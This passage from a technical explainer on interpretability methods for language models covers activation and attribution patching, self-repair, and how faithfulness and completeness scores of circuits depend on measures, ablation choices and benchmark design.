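| Log probability | 0.54 | 0.87 | −0.32 | 0.13 | 0.46 | −0.03 |
| KL divergence | 0.59 | 0.92 | −0.34 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the logit difference gives each component the same graded score in both denoising and noising. Log probability and KL divergence change little near the clean run, so A's score by KL divergence falls from 0.59 in denoising to 0.08 in noising. A cut-off of 0.1 would therefore keep A only in the denoising experiment. KL divergence also gives C a small positive score in the noising experiment, because removing C's effect moves the output away from the full model's.

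The scores aren't shares of a total. Measured by KL divergence, the denoising scores of A and B add up to 1.51. A single patch can also score above 1 if it overshoots the clean value.

Dividing by the gap doesn't change the ranking of components on a single prompt, but it can affect an average over prompts. Suppose a patch adds 1 to the logit difference on each of two prompts, with gaps of 6 and 0.5. The average of the two normalised effects is 1.08, while the average effect divided by the average gap is 0.31. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of logical reasoning in Mistral and Gemma models, averages first and divides afterwards, which stops prompts with tiny gaps from dominating the average. Zhang and Nanda normalised the logit difference but reported probability and KL effects as unnormalised changes.

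### AND and OR gates

Because noising and denoising aren't symmetric, they can rank components differently even when both use the logit difference. Suppose three heads, F, G and H, produce the whole logit difference in another toy model. H independently adds 1 when its activation is clean and subtracts 1 when it is corrupted. F and G feed a gate that adds or subtracts 2. An AND gate adds 2 only if both F and G are clean, while an OR gate adds 2 if at least one is clean. The logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, as before.

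| Head | AND, denoised | AND, noised | OR, denoised | OR, noised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| H | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With the AND gate, denoising ranks H first and misses F and G, while noising ranks F and G above H. The OR gate reverses these results. Patching F and G together gives a score of 0.67 in all four cases, but patching one head at a time wouldn't show this.

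A chain of components can behave like an AND gate. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising identifies both the head and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head's output doesn't help while the word "Peace" is still missing.

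Interactions can also make a group of components look more important than the sum of its members. In factual recall experiments on GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching several adjacent MLP layers together with the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone. With noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, joint patching gave a peak 1.40 times as high for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Part of the difference may come from layers that depend on each other, and part from the shape of the probability curve, since several small increases in a logit can together reach the steep middle of the curve. The curve can't explain all of the difference, because joint patching typically gave a peak at least 20% higher across the measures they compared.

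### Self-repair

Backup heads are the best-known OR gates in real models. They are one form of self-repair, in which later components compensate for part of an ablation's effect. If a component contributes X to the logit difference and later components replace a fraction r of it, ablating the component reduces the logit difference by only (1 − r)X.

*The Hydra Effect* found in 2023 that ablating one attention layer could cause another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might encourage redundancy. Late MLP layers also tended to suppress the model's most likely token. If an ablation makes that token less likely, these layers may suppress it less, which would partly offset the drop without any dedicated backup.

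The 70% compensation estimate mentioned earlier comes from this work. With r = 0.7, a component that contributes 2 to the logit difference would show an effect of only 0.6.

Later evidence suggests that r varies, which makes self-repair harder to correct for. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined individual heads on ordinary text instead of a single task. For each head, the study selected the 2% of tokens on which the head had the largest direct effect, then replaced the head's output on those tokens with its output from other text. Self-repair appeared in many later layers of different models, but it was noisy and incomplete, and its extent varied between heads.

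Such variation can change a ranking. A head that contributes 2 with 70% repair has a measured effect of 0.6, which ranks it below a head that contributes 1 with 20% repair and has a measured effect of 0.8. Comparing the ablation effect with direct logit attribution can reveal the discrepancy, though direct logit attribution has errors of its own. Backup heads affect denoising less, as with any OR gate, but late layers that counteract likely tokens might also reduce the effect of a denoising patch.

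### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which takes a lot of compute in large models. Attribution patching, introduced by Nanda, estimates all the effects at once from the gradient of the measure. For each number in an activation, the gradient gives how fast the measure would change if that number changed slightly.

The derivation treats M as a function of one activation a, with the prompt and the model's weights fixed. Near the corrupted value, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces the function with a straight line:

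M(a_clean) ≈ M(a_corrupted) + (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂M/∂a

Subtracting M(a_corrupted) from both sides gives the estimated effect of denoising, which is the change in the activation times the gradient at the corrupted run. In practice, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store those too.
3. Compute the gradient of M with respect to every activation in the corrupted run, which takes one backward pass.
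4. For each component, multiply the change in each number by its slope and add up the products.

Nanda estimated that attribution patching would be about 30,000 times faster than patching every head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt. He recommended it for finding candidates to test with real patches. Its estimates tend to be reasonable for small changes, such as one head's output, and poor for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. The scores of heads in the same layer add up to the layer's score, but scores don't add up this way across layers, because a later head may depend on an earlier one.

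Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the method to edges and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). Their version estimates noising, so it takes the gradient at the clean run. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimated change in M is

(u_corrupted − u_clean) · ∂M/∂(input of v)

where u_corrupted and u_clean are the outputs of u in the two runs. After scoring all edges, they kept those with the largest absolute scores.

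### How the measure affects the gradient

A gradient method can detect a component only if the measure has a slope where the method computes the gradient. Here are the gradient estimates for the toy components at the clean run, normalised in the same way as the true noising effects:

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| Probability | 0.21 | 0.42 | −0.16 |
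| Log probability | 0.07 | 0.13 | −0.05 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the logit difference, the estimates match the true effects exactly, because the measure is linear in the logits. For probability, the estimated effect of B is 0.42, while the true effect is 0.79. For log probability, the estimate is 0.13 and the true effect is 0.46. These errors would be worse if the model gave the right answer a higher probability, since both slopes approach zero as that probability approaches 1.

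Accuracy has zero gradient almost everywhere, because a tiny change in the logits doesn't alter the top answer except at a tie. Syed and colleagues explain that KL divergence has zero gradient at the clean run because it compares the model with itself there. This puts it at its minimum, zero, where a smooth function has no slope, so every edge gets a score of zero. They avoided the problem by using the task's own measure, such as the logit difference.

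KL divergence does have a nonzero slope at the corrupted run, so it can be used for the denoising version, although the estimates may still be far off. In the toy example, the estimated effect of B on KL divergence is 1.33, but the true effect is 0.92. For probability, the estimate is too low, at 0.19 compared with a true effect of 0.67.

The logit difference can also have this problem in a real model. It is nearly linear in the final residual stream, but the components between an early head and the output are not linear. For example, a later head that attends almost entirely to one token may barely respond to a small change in its input, even if a full patch would shift its attention to another token.

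Syed and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with real patching effects on the Python documentation task, using the logit difference. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and EAP tended to overestimate effects by a factor of about two. When they moved an outlying edge's activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the logit difference rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overstated the total change.

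EAP still recovered the circuits researchers had found by hand for the indirect object task and the task with years better than ACDC did, whether ACDC used KL divergence or the task's own measure. On the Python task, ACDC with KL divergence did best. Rough scores can be enough to separate important edges from unimportant ones. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest.

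### Averaging the gradient along a path

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed the problem of vanishing gradients with EAP-IG, which combines EAP with integrated gradients. Instead of relying on the slope at one point, it averages slopes at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. Li and Subramani, who use a version that scores components rather than edges, write the score of a component as

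(a_corrupted − a_clean) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂M/∂a, for k = 0, 1, …, m − 1

The method computes the gradient for each k by running the model on a mixture of the two prompts. If z is the list of vectors that encode the clean prompt's tokens and z′ is the list for the corrupted prompt, the mixture is z′ + (k/m)(z − z′). With m = 5, the usual choice, the mixtures are 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The method then multiplies the average gradient by the full change in the component's activation.

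This makes KL divergence usable, because only the clean end of the path has zero gradient. Suppose the toy model's logits move in a straight line from their corrupted to their clean values. With five steps, the noising scores are 0.40 for A, 0.80 for B and −0.21 for C, whereas the gradient at the clean run gave zero for all three. With many more steps, the scores approach 0.33, 0.67 and −0.18, which are almost the same as the scores based on logit difference. The true noising effects, measured by KL divergence, are 0.08, 0.41 and 0.02. The EAP-IG scores differ from these because they reflect the slope along the whole path, not just near the clean run. That is an advantage in this example, because EAP-IG identifies C as a negative component and a real noising experiment with KL divergence does not.

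EAP-IG is still an approximation. Integrated gradients reproduce the total change exactly if the path is a straight line in the quantity being scored and the steps are small enough. But EAP-IG interpolates linearly between the token encodings, and the activation of a component deep in the model may follow a curved path between its two end values. Some of the interpolated inputs also don't correspond to any real text.

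*Have Faith in Faithfulness* tested EAP-IG with KL divergence as well as with the tasks' own measures, and compared the resulting circuits with those from plain EAP. Circuits from both methods shared many components with circuits that earlier researchers had found by intervention, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful. High overlap can hide a serious omission. A circuit with 19 of the 20 edges in a chain has 95% overlap with the full chain, but the missing edge may stop the signal altogether. The paper therefore recommends judging circuits by faithfulness instead of overlap.

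Changing the gradient method can alter the ranking as much as changing the task. Li and Subramani scored attention heads and MLP blocks by EAP-IG and by relevance patching (RelP), using the log probability of the right answer for both. RelP modifies the gradient by treating attention patterns and normalisation divisors as constants. The two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of 0.36. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an overlap of 0.23, which is the number of components they shared divided by the number in at least one of them. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Some of the disagreement between methods may arise because RelP took gradients only on the corrupted input.

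### Signed and absolute scores

Researchers can rank components by signed score, which puts those that help most with the task first, or by absolute value, which puts those with the largest effects in either direction first. In the toy model, a fourth component with a score of 0.05 would rank above C (−0.17) by signed score but below it by absolute value.

Whether to rank components by signed or absolute score depends on the purpose of the circuit. A circuit selected by signed score tends to leave out negative components, as ACDC's circuits did when the search maximised the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit with only half of the helpful components can appear to restore all of the model's performance if it also omits every negative one. Ranking by absolute score reduces this risk but doesn't show which components help. The two rankings differ little when noising effects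 are measured by KL divergence, because those effects can't be negative.

Edge rankings also depend on whether absolute values are taken before or after adding up scores across positions in the prompt. An edge that scores 5 at one position and −5 at another totals 0, the same as an edge that does nothing, but its absolute values add up to 10. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods for EAP scores in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Among the top 1% of edges, 17.1% differed between the two rankings. Only 3.9% differed when one method was used on different subsets of the data, so sampling variation doesn't explain most of the gap.

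Adding up absolute values has its own drawback, because many small effects can outweigh one large effect. An edge that scores 1 at each of ten positions ranks above an edge that scores 8 at a single position. When Haklay and colleagues instead ranked edges by their largest absolute score at any position, 17.5% of the edges in the top 1% changed. They recommend scoring each position separately, so that a circuit can include an edge only at the positions where it matters.

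Effects can also cancel between prompts, but this cancellation may be informative. An edge that helps on half of the prompts and harms equally on the other half has no average effect on the task, though it may be important for explaining individual answers. Averaging the absolute values of the effects gives such an edge a positive score, but it also gives one to an edge whose effects only fluctuate randomly around zero.

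### Cut-offs

A ranking doesn't show where the important components end. Zhang and Nanda set the cut-off at two standard deviations from the average effect. This needs no threshold in logits or probability, and multiplying every effect by the same number doesn't change which heads are detected. However, whether a head is detected depends on the effects of the other heads. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a quarter of the values in any set can lie that far from their average, so the method can't detect more than 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads.

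One very strong head can also keep weaker ones below the cut-off. Suppose one of the 144 heads has an effect of 1, four have an effect of 0.1 and the rest have none. The cut-off for positive effects is then about 0.18, and only the strongest head passes. If that head had no effect, the cut-off would fall to 0.04 and the other four would pass. A measure that exaggerates large effects can therefore make smaller ones harder to detect.

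In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, how much the choice of measure mattered depended on the type of corruption. When they swapped names, the logit difference, probability and KL divergence each detected three of the four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. When they added noise instead, the logit difference still detected three, but probability and KL divergence each detected only two.

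Li and Subramani apply a cut-off to each prompt separately. In their main setting, they take the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 prompts and keep those that appear in at least half of the lists. This prevents a few prompts with extreme scores from deciding the result. It also shows how stable the scores are across prompts. With EAP-IG, the components kept made up a median of 88.6% of a prompt's list when the units were heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were single neurons.

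### Measures inside the model

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that researchers can also measure an internal quantity instead of the model's output, such as a name mover head's attention to the right name or the activation of an important neuron. Another option is a probe, a simple function trained to read particular information from the model's activations. The same formulas then give each earlier component's effect on that quantity, which helps to find the part of the circuit that controls one head or neuron.

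Zhang and Nanda used attention to investigate why noise and name swaps gave different results. On clean prompts, the name movers gave an average of 58% of their attention to the right name. Swapping the names exchanged their roles but left the pattern otherwise intact, while noise split attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%. Zhang and Nanda then restored part of the clean activations of the heads that steer the name movers. After a swap, this fully restored the logit difference, with a normalised effect of 1.04, and nearly restored the attention pattern. After noise, the effect was only 0.49 and the attention pattern didn't recover, so the failure could be traced to the name movers' attention.

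*A Implies B* combined output and internal measures in a similar way. Its prompts state rules such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", give the truth values of A, B and D, and ask about C or E. The researchers changed the variable in the question, patched activations from the altered prompt into the original run, and computed the normalised change in the logit difference. In Gemma-2-9B, most MLP blocks scored below 0.1, while a few attention heads had much larger effects.

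They then patched separate parts of those heads. An attention head's queries and keys determine which positions it attends to, and its values carry the information it copies. For one head in layer 19, the query mattered, and over 85% of the head's attention went to the conclusion of the relevant rule. For a head in layer 23, only the values mattered. About half of its attention went to the variable in the question, whichever variable that was, and the head passed on the information stored there. The logit difference alone would have shown that both heads were important, but not that they had different roles.

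Components after the measured point can't mask an effect on an internal measure by compensating for it, as they can with an output measure. But internal measures miss every route to the answer that bypasses that point. Attention is a particularly incomplete measure, since a head can attend strongly to a token and still write little that affects the answer. Like the probability of an answer, attention comes from a softmax, so it is bounded between 0 and 1, and its gradient nearly vanishes close to either bound.

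## Faithfulness scores and what they reward

Once researchers have chosen a circuit, they ablate everything outside it and check how much of the model's behaviour remains. They usually report the result as a percentage, with 100% for a circuit that matches the full model. The same circuit can get quite different percentages, depending on what counts as 0%.

### From a gap to a percentage

Wang and colleagues wrote F(M) for the full model's average logit difference on the indirect object task and F(C) for the average with only the circuit running. They measured faithfulness by the gap between the two:

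|F(M) − F(C)|

"Interpretability in the Wild" reports that its 26-head circuit achieves 87% of the full model's performance. This figure is F(C)/F(M), the ratio of the circuit's logit difference to the full model's, or 3.10/3.56. The gap of 0.46 is 13% of the full model's logit difference.

The plain ratio treats a logit difference of 0 as no performance. That is reasonable for this study's ablation, which replaces activations with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. With every head ablated this way, the model should give the two names similar logits. Other studies insert activations from a prompt with the names swapped. Ablating every component then reproduces the corrupted run, in which the wrong name has the higher logit, so this empty circuit has a negative logit difference (−3 in the toy example).

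To allow for different starting points, Mueller and colleagues follow earlier work in measuring faithfulness from the empty circuit. With m as the chosen measure and ∅ as the empty circuit,

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Faithfulness is 0 if the circuit does no better than the empty circuit and 1 if it matches the full model. Suppose the logit difference is 3 for the model and 2 for the circuit. If the empty circuit's logit difference is 0, faithfulness is 2/3, or 67%, the same as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's. If the empty circuit's logit difference is −3, faithfulness is 5/6, or 83%.

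Subtracting both sides of the formula from 1 shows where the extra 16 points come from:

1 − faithfulness = (m(M) − m(C)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The circuit's logit difference is 1 below the model's in both cases, but that is a third of the distance from 0 to 3 and only a sixth of the distance from −3 to 3. Lowering the zero point makes any shortfall a smaller fraction of the scale. A circuit with a logit difference of 0, which can't tell the names apart, scores 0% on the first scale and 50% on the second.

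The zero point affects comparisons between tasks or studies, though not the ranking of circuits for one task under one kind of ablation. It can also make the score unstable. If the empty circuit scored 2.5, perhaps because the model favours the right answer even without the relevant information, the same circuit would have a faithfulness of −100%.

### Scores above 100%

Neither the plain ratio nor the version measured from the empty circuit has an upper limit when m is the logit difference. In the toy model, noising the negative component C in the clean run raises the logit difference from 3 to 4. A circuit with everything except C therefore scores 133% by the plain ratio, or 117% when measured from an empty circuit with a logit difference of −3. This circuit performs the task better than the model but describes the model less accurately, because it omits C, which is part of how the model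 arrives at its answer.

Leaving out negative components can also mask the absence of helpful ones, as Heimersheim and Nanda warned. This may have happened with a simpler circuit that Wang and colleagues built for comparison. It leaves out both the negative heads and the backup heads, which makes it about half the size of their main circuit. Its gap from the full model was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the main circuit, so it scores better on faithfulness even though it omits more of the known heads. The gap also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a circuit falls short of the model or overshoots it.

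Scores above 100% also occur with probabilities. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at any position, which makes individual neurons easier to interpret. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. The researchers looked for a small set of neurons that could reproduce this prediction with all other neurons set to zero, and scored it by

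F = P(circuit) / P(full model)

where P is the probability of the target token. Eleven neurons were enough to reach an F of about 0.95. Over 16 such prompts, circuits of 20 neurons had an average F of 1.01. For "The cat saw a mouse and started to", F was 1.11, because the neurons outside the circuit on balance made "chase" less likely.

Unlike a ratio of logit differences, F has a ceiling, since no probability can exceed 1. The full model gives "chase" a probability of 81.5%, so F can't rise above 1.23 on that prompt. When the model gives the target 99.9%, the ceiling is 1.001, so even a circuit that greatly overshoots the model in logits would look like an almost perfect match.

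### What remains without the circuit

Faithfulness shows whether a circuit can produce the behaviour alone, but not whether the rest of the model could also produce it. Researchers test the rest of the model by ablating the circuit and leaving everything else running.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, score the result on the same scale as faithfulness. With C̄ for everything outside the circuit, and the numerator and denominator each averaged over prompts,

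completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Despite the name, a lower completeness score is better. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, and its completeness is 0 because removing it has the same effect as removing everything.

If the effects of all components add up, the circuit and its complement together account for the whole difference between the empty circuit and the full model. Faithfulness and completeness then sum to 1, so completeness adds no information. It becomes informative when components interact. Both scores are 1 if the circuit and the rest of the model can each produce the full behaviour, as in an OR gate, and 0 if the behaviour needs both, as in an AND gate. A completeness of 0 is therefore a good sign only when faithfulness is high.

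Completeness can also be negative. When the toy circuit contains everything except C, its complement is C alone, which lowers the logit difference from −3 to −4. Completeness is then −0.17, which indicates that the circuit omits a negative component. The rule that lower completeness is better therefore does not hold below 0.

Arora and colleagues applied the two scores to Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. On a prompt such as "The secretaries near the cars", m was the logit of "have" minus that of "has". They ablated neurons by setting each to its average activation, chose the neurons for their circuits on 300 pairs of prompts, and tested the circuits on 40 others. With RelP, the modified gradient method described earlier, about 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, so on this task, at least, a small circuit can be both sufficient and hard to replace.

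The circuits in the sparse transformer were less consistent. Korznikov and colleagues define completeness as the target's probability with the circuit ablated, divided by its probability in the full model. They don't subtract an empty circuit. At 20 neurons, the median was 0.12, so ablating a typical circuit removed most of the target's probability. Ablating 11 random neurons, by contrast, left the probability of "eat" almost unchanged, with a completeness of 0.998. Some circuits, however, combined high faithfulness with poor completeness:

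| Target | Full model's probability | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 98.3% | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| better | 99.7% | 1.00 | 0.003 |
| chase | 81.5% | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| treasure | 91.7% | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| mirror | 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.63 |

For "mirror", three neurons already gave a faithfulness of 0.96, but ablating them left the target token with 90% of its original probability. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such cases to redundant pathways that support the same token.

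That explanation is plausible, but measuring the effect in probability may exaggerate the redundancy. Ablating the 20-neuron circuit for "mirror" lowers the probability from 99.9% to about 62%. In log odds against all other tokens, this is a drop from about 7 to 0.5. The circuit has a large effect on the logits, but much of it doesn't show up in the probability because the probability curve is nearly flat close to 100%.

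The original completeness test was stricter. Wang and colleagues asked that the circuit and the model stay similar whatever part of the circuit is missing. For every subset K of the circuit's heads, the incompleteness score

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. When K is empty, this is the faithfulness gap. When K is the whole circuit, it compares the empty circuit with the model minus the circuit, which is the difference in the numerator of the newer completeness formula. Between these extremes lie about 67 million other subsets of 26 heads, too many to test.

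The researchers therefore tested only a sample of subsets. Random subsets and whole groups of heads, such as all the name movers, gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. They then built subsets one head at a time, adding whichever head increased the score most. This search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, almost as large as the circuit's logit difference of 3.10. These subsets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

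Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads was enough to reveal the problem with the simpler comparison circuit, because the full model did much better than the circuit when the same heads were removed from both. This circuit had scored better than the main one on faithfulness. Under the step-by-step search, however, both circuits had similarly high incompleteness scores, so the main circuit isn't complete either.

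A further criterion, minimality, tests for unnecessary heads. Removing any head in the circuit should change the circuit's performance once some other set of heads has been removed. All 26 heads passed, but for some the change was only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

### Scoring a method at many sizes

Faithfulness usually changes as a circuit grows, so a comparison at one size may favour whichever method does well there. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues scores methods over a range of sizes. It measures faithfulness relative to the empty circuit, using the logit difference between the correct answers to the clean and corrupted prompts. Ablation replaces activations with those from the corrupted prompt.

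Mueller and colleagues observed that researchers used the word "faithfulness" for two goals: finding components that help with the task, and finding every component that matters, including those that hurt. They defined a score for each. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit with a share k of the model's edges, then

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best.

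A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.8 and one with 1.2 are equally far from the full model, so they contribute equally to CMD, but the second contributes more to CPR. If a method's circuits scored 0.8 at every size below the full model, its CPR would be 0.85 and its CMD would be 0.15. If they scored 1.2 instead, its CMD would still be 0.15, but its CPR would be 1.15, which is higher than the CPR of 1 for a method that reproduced the model perfectly at every size.

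The benchmark computes faithfulness at ten circuit sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. It then uses the trapezoidal rule to estimate the area under the curve through these points. A component counts as all of its outgoing edges, and a single neuron as a corresponding fraction of them. This puts methods that choose whole components at a disadvantage, since each choice uses up many edges.

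The circuit sizes are unevenly spaced, so their weights are very unequal. The circuit with half of the edges accounts for 40% of the score, the full model for 25% and the circuit with a fifth of the edges for 20%. The five smallest circuits together account for 3.4%. For example, random selection in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task has a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, the same scores a method would get if its circuits recovered nothing until they included the whole model.

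This matters because researchers usually want small circuits. ACDC's circuit for the task with years had about 0.2% of the edges. A method whose circuits failed completely at every size up to 2%, and matched the model at every larger size, would still have a CMD of 0.03. Several leading methods score about 0.03 in GPT-2 small, and one can't tell from that score alone whether their smallest circuits work.

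### Which methods lead

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG-inputs, the version of EAP-IG described earlier, generally did best on both scores. A slower variant, EAP-IG-activations, interpolates the activations in each layer instead of the token encodings.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, later tested their own method, GIM, on the same benchmark. The scores below are averages over 11 combinations of model and task:

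| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Information flow routes | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

Information flow routes, the weakest method here apart from random selection, compares the outputs and inputs of components without intervening on the model. GIM changes the gradient to deal with a form of self-repair inside attention heads. If a head divides its attention equally between two positions that contain the same information, suppressing either one has no effect, because the head shifts its attention to the other. The gradient is therefore close to zero for both. GIM flattens the attention pattern during the backward pass, which keeps the gradient from vanishing. It also treats normalisation divisors as constants and halves the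 gradient where two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied.

GIM has a clear lead on CPR, and EAP-IG-inputs is well ahead of plain EAP, but the three are almost level on CMD. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at distinguishing helpful components from harmful ones, a difference that CPR captures but CMD doesn't. Arora and colleagues report that RelP is the best attribution method on the benchmark, but the comparison with GIM doesn't include RelP, so these results don't show which of the two is better.

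Very high CPR scores come from circuits that behave quite differently from the model. For Gemma-2 2B on the indirect object task, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20. The full model always contributes 0.25 to the total, so the smaller circuits must have a weighted average faithfulness of about 3.9. On the toy scale, where the logit difference is −3 for the empty circuit and 3 for the model, a faithfulness of 3.9 would be a logit difference of about 21.

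The same method has a CMD of only 0.04 for this model and task, which is possible only because CPR and CMD are measured on different circuits. For CPR, the benchmark keeps the edges with the highest signed scores, and for CMD those with the highest absolute scores. If a method does well on both, researchers can therefore use its edge scores to build two kinds of circuit, one that excels at the task and another that resembles the model.

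Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) shows how CPR scores a method optimised only to resemble the full model. UGS learns which edges to keep by minimising KL divergence from that model. Its scores have no sign, so both ways of selecting edges give the same circuits. In GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, UGS and EAP-IG-inputs both have a CMD of 0.03. The CPR of UGS is 0.97, close to the 1 that a perfect copy would get but far below the 1.85 of EAP-IG-inputs.

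Patching every edge instead of approximating its effect with gradients doesn't guarantee good circuits either. On this task, it gave the best CMD in GPT-2 small (0.02), but in Qwen-2.5 0.5B its CMD was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG-inputs. Mueller and colleagues note that they used fewer prompts for this method because it is slow, and that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of removing many edges together.

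They also trained a small model to contain a known circuit and checked how well each method separated the circuit's edges from the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect, EAP-IG-activations scored highest, at 0.81. EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.71, slightly below plain EAP at 0.73, and real patching scored 0.28, below random selection at 0.44. These results come from only one artificial model, but they suggest that the method with the best faithfulness scores isn't necessarily the best at finding the right edges.

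### The dispute over negative components

Edin and colleagues object that CMD penalises methods for correctly detecting negative components. These components have high absolute scores, so they enter the circuit early, which lowers the circuit's faithfulness and makes CMD worse.

In a small example, four helpful components each add 1 to the logit difference and a negative component subtracts 2, so the empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 2. If components are ranked by absolute value, a method that estimates every effect correctly puts the negative component first, while a method that wrongly scores it near zero puts it last.

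| Components in circuit | Faithfulness, negative first | Faithfulness, negative last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 1.2 |
| Average distance from 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

If each size has equal weight, the method that overlooked the negative component gets the better distance score, 0.4 against 1. For CPR, components are ranked by signed score, so both methods put the negative component last and average 1.2. A method that mistook the negative component for a helpful one would put it first and average 0, so CPR does penalise sign errors.

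The objection is sound against CMD as a test of rankings, but weaker against CMD as a measure of circuits. A circuit that consists mostly of a negative component does behave unlike the full model, and a high CMD correctly reflects that. CPR has the opposite weakness, because it keeps rising as a circuit's performance moves further above the model's.

Mueller and colleagues keep both scores because each serves a goal they consider valid. CPR suits a researcher who wants to know which components promote a behaviour, while CMD suits one who wants to explain the model's whole algorithm, including cases where the behaviour is undesirable.

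The choice of score also affected the outcome of a competition based on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes submissions from three teams, covering eight circuit-finding methods. Each submission needed circuits at nine of the ten sizes, since the tenth is the full model, and the organisers tested them on prompts the teams hadn't seen.

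The strongest CPR scores came from a hybrid method that averages the edge scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a pruning method that starts from EAP-IG's scores. In GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, the hybrid reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs, but its CMD of 0.03 was no better. The hybrid has results for only three combinations of model and task.

Another team kept the EAP-IG scores but selected edges differently. It repeatedly resampled the prompts and discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples. It then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the most helpful edges and the rest with the edges with the highest absolute scores. This compromise between the two selection rules limits how many negative edges can enter a small circuit.

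Arad and colleagues single out this submission for its CMD scores, but its advantage over EAP-IG-inputs was small and inconsistent. To two decimal places, it was better on three of nine combinations, equal on three and worse on three, including Llama-3.1 8B on simple multiple-choice questions, where it scored 0.45 against 0.14. Many of the other differences were only 0.01, and a change of 0.025 in the faithfulness of the half-size circuit could produce a difference of that size. On CPR, it beat EAP-IG-inputs on seven of the nine. The organisers concluded that there was no clear winner and that the best method seemed to depend on the score.

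## How far faithfulness claims depend on method

Even with a fixed formula, a circuit's faithfulness score depends on how the experimenter ablates, or disables, the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested this on three published circuits, including the one for the indirect object task. That circuit's published score is 87%, meaning that its logit difference is 87% of the full model's. When they kept this measure but changed the details of the ablation, the scores ranged from below 0% to well above 100%.

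By one count, testing a circuit's faithfulness involves six choices. Experimenters decide how finely to divide the model; whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths from input to output; what values to insert; at which token positions to intervene; whether to use noising or denoising; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of seven earlier studies made the same six choices.

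### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions in the sentence. To test it, however, they ablated the heads outside the circuit and left every connection between the remaining heads intact. The averages they inserted came from about seven sentences for each template. Miller and colleagues changed one detail of this test at a time:

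| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of heads | Much higher |
| Insert activations from a single sentence instead of averages | Lower (not statistically significant when ablating edges) |
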